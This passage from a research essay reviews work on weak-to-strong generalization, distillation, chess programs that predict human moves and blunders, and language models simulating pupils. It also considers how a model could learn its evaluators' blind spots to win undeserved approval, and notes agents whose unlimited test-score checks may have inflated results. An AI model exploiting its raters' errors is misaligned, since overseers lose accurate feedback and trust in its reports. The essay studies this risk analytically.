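Earlier research on distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), also found that copying is harder than it seems. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it had the capacity to match it. The student did match closely in an easy case, where the teacher was a small network that had learned to read handwritten digits from only 200 examples and was about 85% accurate. After training on hundreds of thousands of images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, including ones the teacher got wrong.

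With larger networks and a harder set of photographs, agreement between student and teacher on test images stayed below 80%. More data, different training methods and a larger student made little difference. In one experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, since the student could have had the teacher's own weights, but training did not achieve it.

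Stanton and colleagues then started some students from a mix of the teacher's weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mix, the student still ended up far from matching the teacher. At 37.5%, their agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

Later studies of image networks report similar limits. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher was always below 100%. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) found about the same agreement in all four teacher-student pairs it compared. Both results suggest that extra capacity does not by itself produce a closer copy, though neither shows the decline with size that Burns and colleagues saw.

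The theory of universal machines shows only that a large enough computer can run a smaller one's program, but these students had to find such a program by gradient descent. A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the problem to emulating an old game console, which takes a much more powerful computer than the console itself. The post predicts that students will start copying their supervisors again once the gap in ability is large enough.

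### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would also copy fewer human errors. Their strong models had learned from a vast amount of text written by people, but had not been trained to predict what small language models would say. A model trained on human text may already represent how people think, including the mistakes they make, so it could easily learn to imitate a person. They call this difference "imitation saliency", and because of it their results could look better than what developers would get with human evaluators. For the same reason, they remained concerned about the "human simulator" in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge.

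In the distillation experiments, a student that started close enough to its teacher's weights could copy the teacher almost perfectly, while one that started further away could not. Pretraining on human text might similarly make it easier for a language model to copy people. This is only an analogy, since nobody knows how close pretraining brings a model to any particular evaluator. The forum post also predicts that GPT-4 would have copied its small supervisor model more easily if its pretraining data had included large amounts of text from that model.

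Burns and colleagues also worried that the language tasks resembled material in the students' pretraining data, which would make correct answers unusually easy to elicit. They tested this with image models pretrained without labels. The supervisor, an older network, AlexNet, was 56.6% accurate. Two students trained on its labels reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of their respective gaps. Students can therefore outperform a supervisor on a task that was not in their pretraining, but Burns and colleagues did not test whether human errors are easier to copy.

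### Replications and explanations since 2023

EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them. This was only weak evidence of a general benefit, but the 2023 results had also shown little effect for models of about this size.

The inverse scaling has had much less follow-up. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that agreement with the supervisor fell from 0.90 to 0.87 as students grew. It describes this as a sign both that larger students imitate less and that they still imitate closely. The decline is small, and the figures combine agreement on correct labels with agreement on errors, so they are weak evidence for the 2023 trend. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong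 models from three families overfitted to a weak supervisor's wrong labels on mathematics problems, which it attributes to their ability to fit data well.

Theorists have since tried to explain why students improve on their supervisors at all. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a result for models that predict numbers:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

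where misfit is how far the student's predictions remain from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student gains exactly because it fails to copy. However, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such proofs often assume that the student is able to represent the truth, and do not explain why the student usually has to be larger than its supervisor.

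*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarizes another line of theory, which holds that students improve when they cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor wrongly rejects a few answers that the student cannot distinguish from many answers the supervisor accepts. To copy the mistakes, the student would have to reject the similar answers too, and would match fewer labels overall. This protection disappears when the mistakes follow a pattern the student can easily detect. For example, a language model can copy the mistakes of a rater who always prefers the smoother summary, because it can easily recognize smooth prose.

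Other explanations rely on details of training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several, such as stronger penalties on complicated solutions and stopping before the student has absorbed all the supervisor's errors. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues derive mathematical limits on the student's error, which imply that too much optimization can make the student rely too heavily on weak labels. If so, a student's failure to copy its supervisor may partly reflect how long and how hard developers train it, and more training could make it copy more.

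Better methods have also greatly increased recovery. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on a much smaller model's judgments of chatbot answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days. The agents could check their scores on the test questions without limit, which may have inflated that figure, but their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data.

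One of the agents' methods models the supervisor's errors. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong from clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the larger model agrees, then corrects the labels and trains the student on them. This recovered 78% of the gap. So knowing an evaluator's mistakes, which would help a model win undeserved approval, can also help developers remove them from the training data. But when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

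*Trust Functions* (2026) also filters out unreliable labels, and reports that training on the remaining labels works almost as well as training on correct ones. The method needs a small set of correct answers, and it estimates each label's reliability from the supervisor's internal activity, which developers cannot observe in a person.

### People as the weak supervisors

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used both small models and hurried people as supervisors. With small models as supervisors, the stronger student models again did better than their supervisors at mathematics, database queries and following instructions, but they learned some of their supervisors' errors and performed well below what they could achieve with correct training data.

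For the human version, online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one or two minutes on each. The researchers split the answers in half, trained a copy of Llama 3 70B on each half, and had each copy answer the instructions from the other half. They did this because a model is more likely to repeat a mistake when it answers an instruction from its own training data. Other workers then compared the new answers with the originals. For more than 20% of the instructions, they chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence. In one case, a worker had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and the model gave the correct meaning.

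Ye and colleagues then trained the models further on comparisons between answers, using direct preference optimization. When small models made both the original answers and the comparisons, the models improved little or not at all. When the comparisons were unreliable, the researchers had to keep the model close to its starting point so that it wouldn't overfit to them, but this also kept it from unlearning earlier mistakes. The workers' comparisons were less of a problem, apparently because everyday answers are fairly easy to judge even in a hurry.

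Human labels may add little when a model already knows the task well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels and reports that it matches or exceeds human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. A student model that corrects hurried workers' labels may therefore rely mostly on what it learned in pretraining.

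Ye and colleagues acknowledge that people under time pressure may make different mistakes from people who lack the knowledge to judge. A slip like the one about random forests is probably rare, which gives a model little chance to learn it as a pattern. The human study also used only one size of student model, so it could not test whether larger models copy fewer human errors. Burns and colleagues had suggested having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Researchers could do this with student models of several sizes and measure how often each repeats the children's mistakes, to find out whether the inverse scaling found in 2023 also occurs with human supervisors.

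## Predicting weaker players' moves in chess

Online chess provides far more examples of human mistakes than any experiment with third-grade supervisors could. Computers have played better than any person since about 2005, so a lack of skill doesn't limit how well a program can imitate a human player. Lichess, the free website behind most of this research, gives each player a rating that measures skill. The average rating there was 1525 in 2020, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. The site records every position, the move the player chose and how long the player took, so researchers know nearly everything the player could see when deciding.

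### Weakened engines and human players

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tested which programs could predict the move a person would play, rather than the best move. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model correctly predicts the human's move. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 games from each. They excluded each player's first five moves, which people often memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds left, leaving about 500,000 positions per band.

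The researchers compared three families of programs. Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with rules that human experts wrote. Chess websites usually weaken such engines by limiting how many moves ahead they search, so the researchers tested 15 versions with depth limits from 1 to 15. Leela is a neural network that learns by playing against itself. They tested eight versions from different stages of its training, from near-random play to superhuman strength. Maia uses Leela's type of network but is trained on human games, with a separate network and 12 million games for each band. The table shows the best result of selected versions.

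| Program | Highest accuracy | Band where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Limiting Stockfish's search depth made it play worse but did not make it play like a weak human player. Across all rating bands, the Stockfish versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was usually the best predictor of even fairly weak players' moves, although it plays far better than they do. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found the same on newer games. In its lowest skill group, depth 15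 matched 36.9% of moves, compared with 36.2% at depth 3 and 36.0% at depth 9.

Weak players often find the best move, especially when it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. A strong engine predicts these moves correctly, while a weakened engine misses some of them and makes different mistakes from the ones people make. But the strong engine always picks the move it rates highest, so it can never predict a move it rates as a mistake. Similarly, a model that predicted the rater of the water-filter summaries by working out which summary was better would predict her correct choices but miss every error it could exploit.

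Leela's stronger versions predicted human moves better than Stockfish did, but they did not target a skill level either. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Only the Maia networks targeted a skill level, each predicting best near the rating band it was trained on. Their lowest result, 46%, came from using the 1900 network to predict 1100-rated players, and it equaled the best result of any other program on any band.

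Maia predicts moves without searching ahead. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search is crucial to strong play. Showing the network the previous six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points. The networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, which suggests that much of what Maia learned applies to chess players in general.

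### Predicting blunders

Maia predicted good moves more often than bad ones, but it predicted both better than Leela did. The 2020 study also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test positions preceded blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A network given only the board position was right 67.7% of the time. Adding the players' ratings, the time remaining and an engine's score for the position raised this to 71.7%.

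These networks did far better than the move-predicting networks at the same task. A model can therefore learn when people are likely to go wrong without being the best predictor of what they will do. Another test used positions that many people had faced, and networks predicted whether more than 10% of those people had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that grouping decisions reduced the noise, much as averaging the clinicians' ratings did for Goldberg. The two tests used different kinds of positions, so the improvement may also have other causes.

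To exploit its evaluators, a model mostly needs this second kind of knowledge, because averages are enough for gaining approval.

### From Maia to Maia-3

The original Maia networks were trained separately for different skill levels, so their predictions could be inconsistent. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and still better players would find it again. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with skill in 1% of sampled positions for the original networks and 27% for Maia-2.

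Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) treated chess games like text in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, training a language-model-style network called Allie to predict the next move in 91 million games. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. In games against 2,412 people, a version that searched longer where it expected a human to think longer stayed within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average.

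*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3, now the most accurate general model of human moves. On a shared test of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, reached 53.7% on the same test, though nobody had designed it to play chess. Its training data may have included many recorded games, but its score shows that general training on text can produce a good predictor of people in a specialized field.

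Larger versions of Maia-3 predicted human moves more accurately. Accuracy was 55.4% with 5 million parameters, 56.6% with 23 million and 57.1% with 79 million. Burns and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when larger students agreed less with their weak supervisors. One likely reason for the difference is that Maia-3 learned chess only from human games, so it had no better answer of its own to give instead. Burns's students had already learned a lot about the tasks before they were trained on any labels. Maia-3 also had far more human decisions to learn from.

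### How much of the rest is noise

Maia-3 still mispredicts 43% of moves. Monroe and colleagues suspect it is close to the noise ceiling for weak and average players, where accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. A larger network improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Monroe and colleagues explain that weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, while strong players are more consistent but their moves are harder to work out.

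A plateau in accuracy is only indirect evidence of noise, because all the models that level off may lack the same information. When Monroe and colleagues gave their 5-million-parameter network the previous seven positions along with the current one, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains for low-rated players. The earlier positions add almost nothing about which move is best, so they must help mainly by revealing something about the player, such as a plan or a weakness. The variation in moves that this information explains was noise to a model that saw only the current board. Extending the record to 31 positions brought no further improvement.

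Measuring a player's consistency directly would require the same player to face the same position several times. In ordinary games this almost never happens after the opening, and a player who sees a position again may remember it. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares AI models with people learning games, describes a similar obstacle. Its participants' paths diverged within a few steps, and nobody replayed a level with the same knowledge as before. It suggests measuring consistency after players have mastered the rules. Chess researchers could similarly hide repeated positions, weeks apart, in a long series of puzzles. They could also use positions that thousands of people have faced. In each position, the share of equally rated players who chose the most popular move is the highest accuracy possible for a model that knows only their rating.

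For the very best players, adding calculation recovers some of the missing accuracy. In *Matilda* (2026), Carlson had Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 considered most likely, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the results. For players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. The engine's evaluations helped much less between 2800 and 2900, and Carlson had few of them for players below that. In Go, a similar system improved predictions of professionals but not of strong amateurs.

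The improvement came from cases where the player chose the engine's favorite move. The engine's extra ability made predictions of other moves slightly worse. When players rated above 2800 chose one of those moves, the combined system's log loss was 3.8% higher than Maia-3's.

### Models of one player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how much training on a player's own games improves predictions of that player's moves. They fine-tuned a Maia network for each of 400 Lichess players rated between 1000 and 2000, each with at least 20,000 games. The personal models predicted their players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points better than the Maia network closest to each player's rating, though the researchers had expected little benefit. The personal models were better at predicting both serious mistakes and good moves. The results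 were much the same on games from a later month, so the models had learned fairly stable habits.

The gain depended heavily on how many games a player had.

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made predictions worse, probably because the network overfitted. It took about 5,000 games to gain 2 points and at least 20,000 to gain 4.

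The researchers also used the personal models to identify players. Given 100 games by one of the 400, they checked whose model predicted the most moves. This picked the right person 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Using only the player's blunders, the success rate was 99%, so people's mistakes are at least as distinctive as their good moves.

Identifying a player from their games is much easier than predicting their moves. One hundred games contain about 4,000 of the player's moves. If the right model predicts 55% of them and a wrong one 50%, they will get about 2,200 and 2,000 right, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 32. A small advantage on each move therefore makes identification almost certain, even though the right model mispredicts 45% of the moves. Opening habits also help a lot with identification. With only ten games, the method identified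 86% of players from all their moves but 11% when it ignored each player's first 15 moves.

### Learning a player from 20 games

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. The paper's system, Maia4All, needs about 20 games from a new player because it is first trained on other players' games. It starts with Maia-2, which represents each player only by skill level, and retrains it on "prototype" players with long records so that it learns a separate representation of each one.

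For a new player, a second network compares their few games with the prototypes' games and finds the most similar prototypes. A weighted average of those prototypes' descriptions is the new player's starting description. Maia4All then adjusts that description to fit the new player's moves and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

With 20 games, or about 800 moves, Maia4All's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the 2022 method achieved with 5,000 games. With 500 games, it reached 53.7%. The mixture bound on learning a person suggests why this works: a model that has already learned the common types of player needs much less evidence about a new one. But the method still required long records from the prototype players. After 20 games, Maia4All is also far from a complete model of a player, as its accuracy is only about 2 points higher than that of a model given only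 the player's rating.

Some of what looks like noise in players' moves is also individual habit. With about 2,500 games per player, one version of Maia4All raised prediction accuracy for players rated up to 1600 from 50.1% to 52.3%, so those players were somewhat more predictable than they appeared when modeled by skill level.

It is unclear how much information about the individual player would add to Maia-3, which already learns something about the player from the last few positions. Carlson gave Matilda a list of 32 numbers describing each player. For a new player, this started to help after about 60 moves, or two games. Among players rated above 2500, it improved log loss slightly but left accuracy at 62.8%. Carlson concludes that style is a preference among reasonable moves and rarely changes which one is most likely. Log loss improved more for weaker players, by 1.4% for those rated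 1000 to 1250 and 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. These gains are far smaller than those of 2022, but 32 numbers can hold much less information about a player than a network retrained on tens of thousands of games.

### Style and simulated opponents

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) argue that move accuracy is a poor measure of style because people vary their moves. When they adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a limited search then cut it to 26.3%.

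By the researchers' own measure, however, the search made the models more like the players. The researchers placed each move on a map with 225 cells, where similar moves lie close together, and compared how often the player's moves and the model's moves fell in each cell. With the search, the distance between the player's distribution and the model's fell from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means the two are identical. Two samples of the same player's real games were 0.046 apart.

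They acknowledge that search may simply spread the model's moves more evenly over the map. Even if the resemblance is real, it concerns a player's moves as a whole, not the move that player would make in a given position. A simulated rater that matched a human rater only overall would reveal little about which omissions she misses.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether models of chess players play each other the way the real players do. Hanna trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against opponents outside the group. Each of the 28 possible pairs of models then played 10,000 games. Hanna compared these with 1,609 real games between the same players using total variation distance, where a lower value means a closer match.

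One method of personalizing the models reduced the distance between real and simulated openings from 0.555 to 0.437, but it did not bring the simulated wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. Another method reduced the distance for wins, draws and losses from 0.164 to 0.150 and had little effect on openings. With so few real games per pair, even a perfect simulation would show some distance. The small samples may also account for part of the improvement in openings.

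Hanna then tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players. With the first method, the correct assignment matched the real openings best, so the models had learned something about each player that carried over to opponents missing from the training data. A player's openings probably carry over more easily than the rest of their game, because elite players prepare openings in advance and reuse them.

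### Chess players and evaluators

A chess player, like a rater comparing summaries, makes many separate judgments with limited time and knowledge, about problems that a machine can solve better. In both cases, being better at the task is not enough for a model to predict which mistakes the person will make. Stockfish, which had no data about people, predicted beginners' moves poorly. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it starts with an advantage over Stockfish in predicting people's mistakes.

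Accuracy at predicting chess moves is not comparable to accuracy at predicting ratings. A typical chess position offers 20 or more legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 5% of the time and 57% is a strong result. When an evaluator compares two summaries, random guessing is right half the time. But a chess model only has to rank a short, known list of moves, while a language model has to find an answer its evaluator will approve among countless possible ones.

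Few evaluators leave as much data as these players did. Five thousand games contain about 200,000 decisions. A rater who compared 100 pairs every working day would take about eight years to make that many decisions, but only eight days to make the 800 that Maia4All needs. A developer with long records from many raters could use them as prototypes. Without such records, the model would depend on what it had learned about people in general.

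Chess players can also see the whole position on the board. Researchers can use an engine to check every move and tell mistakes from matters of taste, which is often impossible with chatbot answers. And players want to win, whereas a rater may lose nothing by approving a bad summary.

Finally, the players in these studies could not react to the predictions, because the models learned from games that were already over. An evaluator, however, sees answers from a model that has trained on her earlier verdicts, so she may notice what the answers leave out and change how she judges.

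## Language models imitating people who know less

Unlike Maia-3, which learned only from human players, a language model playing a child on a reading test usually knows the right answers and has to avoid giving them where the child would go wrong. Researchers call it competence leakage when a simulated person shows knowledge or skill that the real person lacks. Most of their experiments use simulated pupils, because schools keep records of which questions real pupils get wrong. A model imitating the rater of the water-filter summaries would have the same difficulty, even though an evaluator judges answers instead of giving them. It would have to ignore an appendix it had read.

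### Simulated fifth-graders

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who had given more than 71,000 answers to reading-comprehension questions. They gave each model a text and a question, told it to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and reminded it that the pupil might not always be right. The models answered the same sets of questions as 1,198 of the children.

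Those children answered 68.7% correctly. All six models scored at least 95%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 98.5%. Random guessing scored 37.8%, but the spread of its scores was closer to the children's. Balog and Bakken measured the difference in spread with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the children was 0.518 for guessing, 0.732 for GPT-5.4 and 0.773 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 0.006 for a second group of real children. The less capable GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came slightly closer to the children than the stronger models from the same companies.

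The instruction may explain part of this result. If 70% of children answer a question correctly, the typical child's answer is the correct one. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore score far above 68.7%, even if it could predict exactly how many children miss each question. To match the spread of real scores, it would have to give wrong answers as often as children do. Balog and Bakken asked the models for answers, not for estimates of how many children would miss each question, so their test cannot distinguish a model that can't predict these error rates from one that can but doesn't use them when answering.

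The questions the models missed only weakly matched the ones children found hard. Question difficulty correlated at 0.895 between two halves of the children, but at only 0.24 to 0.33 between the models and the children. Random guessing reached 0.41, presumably because questions with several boxes to tick, which the children found hardest, are also harder to guess than true-or-false questions. However, a model that almost never errs leaves few mistakes to compare, and this alone would keep its correlation low.

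Balog and Bakken then restricted what the models could see. In one version, a model read the text, wrote down at most four facts and answered the questions from those facts alone. This reduced the gap between the model's average score and the children's from 29 percentage points to 13 for GPT-5.4, and from 29 to 3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Keeping a random selection of facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones, so the improvement came from removing information rather than from accurately predicting what a child remembers.

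Cruder remedies failed. When Balog and Bakken told two models to act as below-average students, one of them mostly did not follow the instruction. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones until the average score matched the children's produced results that had almost no correlation with the questions' real difficulty.

The memory limit works because the model no longer has the text, so it doesn't have to ignore it. A developer could likewise make a simulated rater miss the low-flow condition by deleting the appendix, but only after finding out that the real rater skips it.

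### Keeping up a misconception in conversation

Simulated pupils also have to stay ignorant while someone questions them. The US-based Educational Testing Service builds simulated pupils for teachers to practice on. Each one has a written profile of what the pupil knows, how they reason and what they get wrong. A profile might specify that a third-grader always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and so works out 52 − 38 as 26.

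Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 transcripts of teachers talking to these simulated pupils, containing 3,339 pupil utterances. They chose transcripts in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the pupil's profile, so the study shows the direction of departures but not how often they occur. Knowledge or methods beyond the profile accounted for 37% of violations in a first-grade addition task, 67% in a third-grade subtraction task and 55% in a fifth-grade science task. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil recognized its own misconception or learned from the conversation when it wasn't supposed to. Over-competence made up most of the violations in subtraction and science, but at most 44% in addition.

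Xu and colleagues then returned to moments when OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence, and tried five model configurations on each. When GPT-5.3-chat received the teacher's question without the preceding conversation, it broke the profile again in 62% of tries on subtraction and 22% on science. With the conversation included, the rates were 70% to 90% on subtraction and 33% to 47% on science, depending on how the researchers supplied the conversation. Tests that use isolated questions will therefore tend to understate leakage.

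More capable models generally leaked less. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, it slightly reduced leakage on isolated questions but slightly increased it in conversations. AI judges decided most of the cases, and people who checked about 200 of their verdicts agreed with 81% of them. The comparison also puts GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage, because every test case was one it had failed.

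Stronger models were worse at imitating fifth-graders but better at keeping to these profiles, most likely because the instructions differed. Balog and Bakken's prompt gave little more than an age and a country, so a model had to work out which mistakes to make. The Educational Testing Service's profiles specified the mistakes, so a model could do well by following instructions closely. A developer could write a similar profile for an evaluator, but it could list only the blind spots that somebody had already noticed.

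### Reproducing a mistake from its description

A model that is told about a person's misconception still has to work out what errors it leads to. In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) gave models multiple-choice mathematics questions, each with a description of a student's misconception, and asked which wrong answer that student would choose. For example, a student who believes that the range of a set of numbers is its largest member would say that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17, when it is 27.

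| Model | Solves the problem | Picks the student's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

All four models were much worse at reproducing mistakes than at solving the problems. But the two models that were best at solving the problems were also the best at reproducing mistakes, so being able to solve a problem did not prevent a model from reproducing a wrong answer.

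Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Ross and Andreas point out that a description such as "does not find the largest number minus the smallest" fits many wrong answers, and no model can reliably pick the intended answer when a test item's description is that vague. Expert teachers wrote both the wrong answers and the descriptions, so the test measures how well a model agrees with teachers' accounts of errors, which may differ from the errors students make.

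Ross and Andreas tried to improve the weakest model, Llama, without examples of human mistakes. Their method, MISTAKE, has the model propose a wrong answer, infer a misconception that would explain it, then simulate a student with that misconception. If the simulated student arrives at the same wrong answer, the example counts for more in training. This raised Llama's score from 40.8% to 44.4%. A model can apparently learn a little about human error by checking its own guesses for consistency, but far less than it would need to match its mathematical ability.

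### Predicting the pupil instead of playing the part

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HACHIMI-II* that a model should predict what a pupil will do rather than role-play the pupil, because role-play requires it to suppress what it knows, while prediction can use that knowledge. In one of their examples, a student walks 300 meters to the next town at 10 meters per minute and returns at 15. The trip takes 30 minutes out and 20 back, so the average speed is 600/50, or 12 meters per minute. A pupil who is weak at word problems may just average 10 and 15 and answer 12.5. According to Jiang and colleagues, a model can foresee this error only if it knows how to calculate an average speed and can tell where the pupil will depart from that method.

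Their system first has a language model summarize the pupil's earlier answers in the third person and add details from a similar pupil in a large collection of invented ones. The model then predicts how the real pupil will handle the current question, including what they understand, whether and where they will go wrong, and how confident they will be. A fixed set of rules turns this prediction into constraints, such as including one concrete error at a certain step and writing no more than three sentences. Finally, the model writes the pupil's answer, and tries again if it breaks a constraint.

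Jiang and colleagues compared this with several kinds of role-play, all using the same model, Qwen3.5-397B. In one, the model had the same summary of the student, so hidden information could not explain any difference. The table shows the share of correct answers in the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with 7,200 students divided into thirds by their real scores.

| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
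|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Role-play with a summary of the student | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| HACHIMI-II | 15% | 39% | 68% |

Role-play sometimes made simulated students too weak rather than too capable. On a set of Chinese third-grade mathematics questions, role-played students answered about 50% correctly, while real students answered 83% correctly. Nearly all the role-played students had the same ability, which had little to do with the real students' ability.

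In tutoring conversations, the role-playing models made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where the real learner had made one. HACHIMI-II reproduced the real error, with the same type of knowledge, step and cause, in 31.5% of cases in one dataset and 56.5% in a second. The best role-play reproduced it in 17.2% and 11.0%. HACHIMI-II also made many errors that the learners did not. In the second dataset, its published scores imply that only about a quarter of its errors matched a real one.

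Individual answers also remained hard to predict. On the Chinese questions, HACHIMI-II correctly predicted whether a pupil would be right or wrong 75% of the time, but a program that predicted "right" for every pupil, using no information about them, would have been correct about 83% of the time.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the step that predicts how the pupil will handle the question, the simulated Brazilian students' average rose from 38% to 80%, even though the model still had the third-person summary. The improvement over role-play therefore did not come from writing about the pupil in the third person. The model apparently had to commit to a specific error before it wrote the answer. The study did not test asking a model what the pupil would answer with no further steps, so it doesn't show how much changing the question in this way would achieve by itself.

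A model that seeks a rater's approval is free to predict her in this way, since it never has to play her.

### Training on what people really said

The training target matters as well as the task. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations. One method rewarded the model when an AI judge, following a short rubric, found its line complete and close in meaning to the real one. The other raised the probability the model assigned to the line the person actually wrote. Gandhi and colleagues tried both methods with and without letting the model reason first. Two people then chose the more natural reply from pairs of real and generated ones, without knowing which was which.

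| Training | Average log-probability of real replies (higher is better) | Generated reply preferred to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| AI judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| AI judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of real replies, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the models it rewarded wrote long, over-obliging replies and became much worse at predicting people. Reasoning made this worse, and helped only when training rewarded thoughts that made the real reply more probable. The advantage over the AI judge is very large, but 100 conversations are too few to separate the last two rows, and a natural reply is not necessarily the one a given person would make.

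Training a model as an assistant seems to have a similar but milder effect. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. Across five collections of conversations, the base models predicted human utterances about as well as their own. The instruction-trained versions predicted their own utterances very well but human ones much less well.

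The base models also produced more varied and more humanlike replies, though they sometimes went off topic or lost track of what the speaker wanted. The best results came from having a base model write several replies and an instruction-trained model choose among them.

Kang and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken the effects of assistant training for failures of language models in general. Their evidence supports this claim for style and variety. However, they used open models with at most 24 billion parameters, and they measured how well the models imitate the way people talk, not whether they imitate gaps in people's knowledge. A base model might write like a fifth-grader and still correctly answer reading questions that a fifth-grader would miss.

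### Judging new board games

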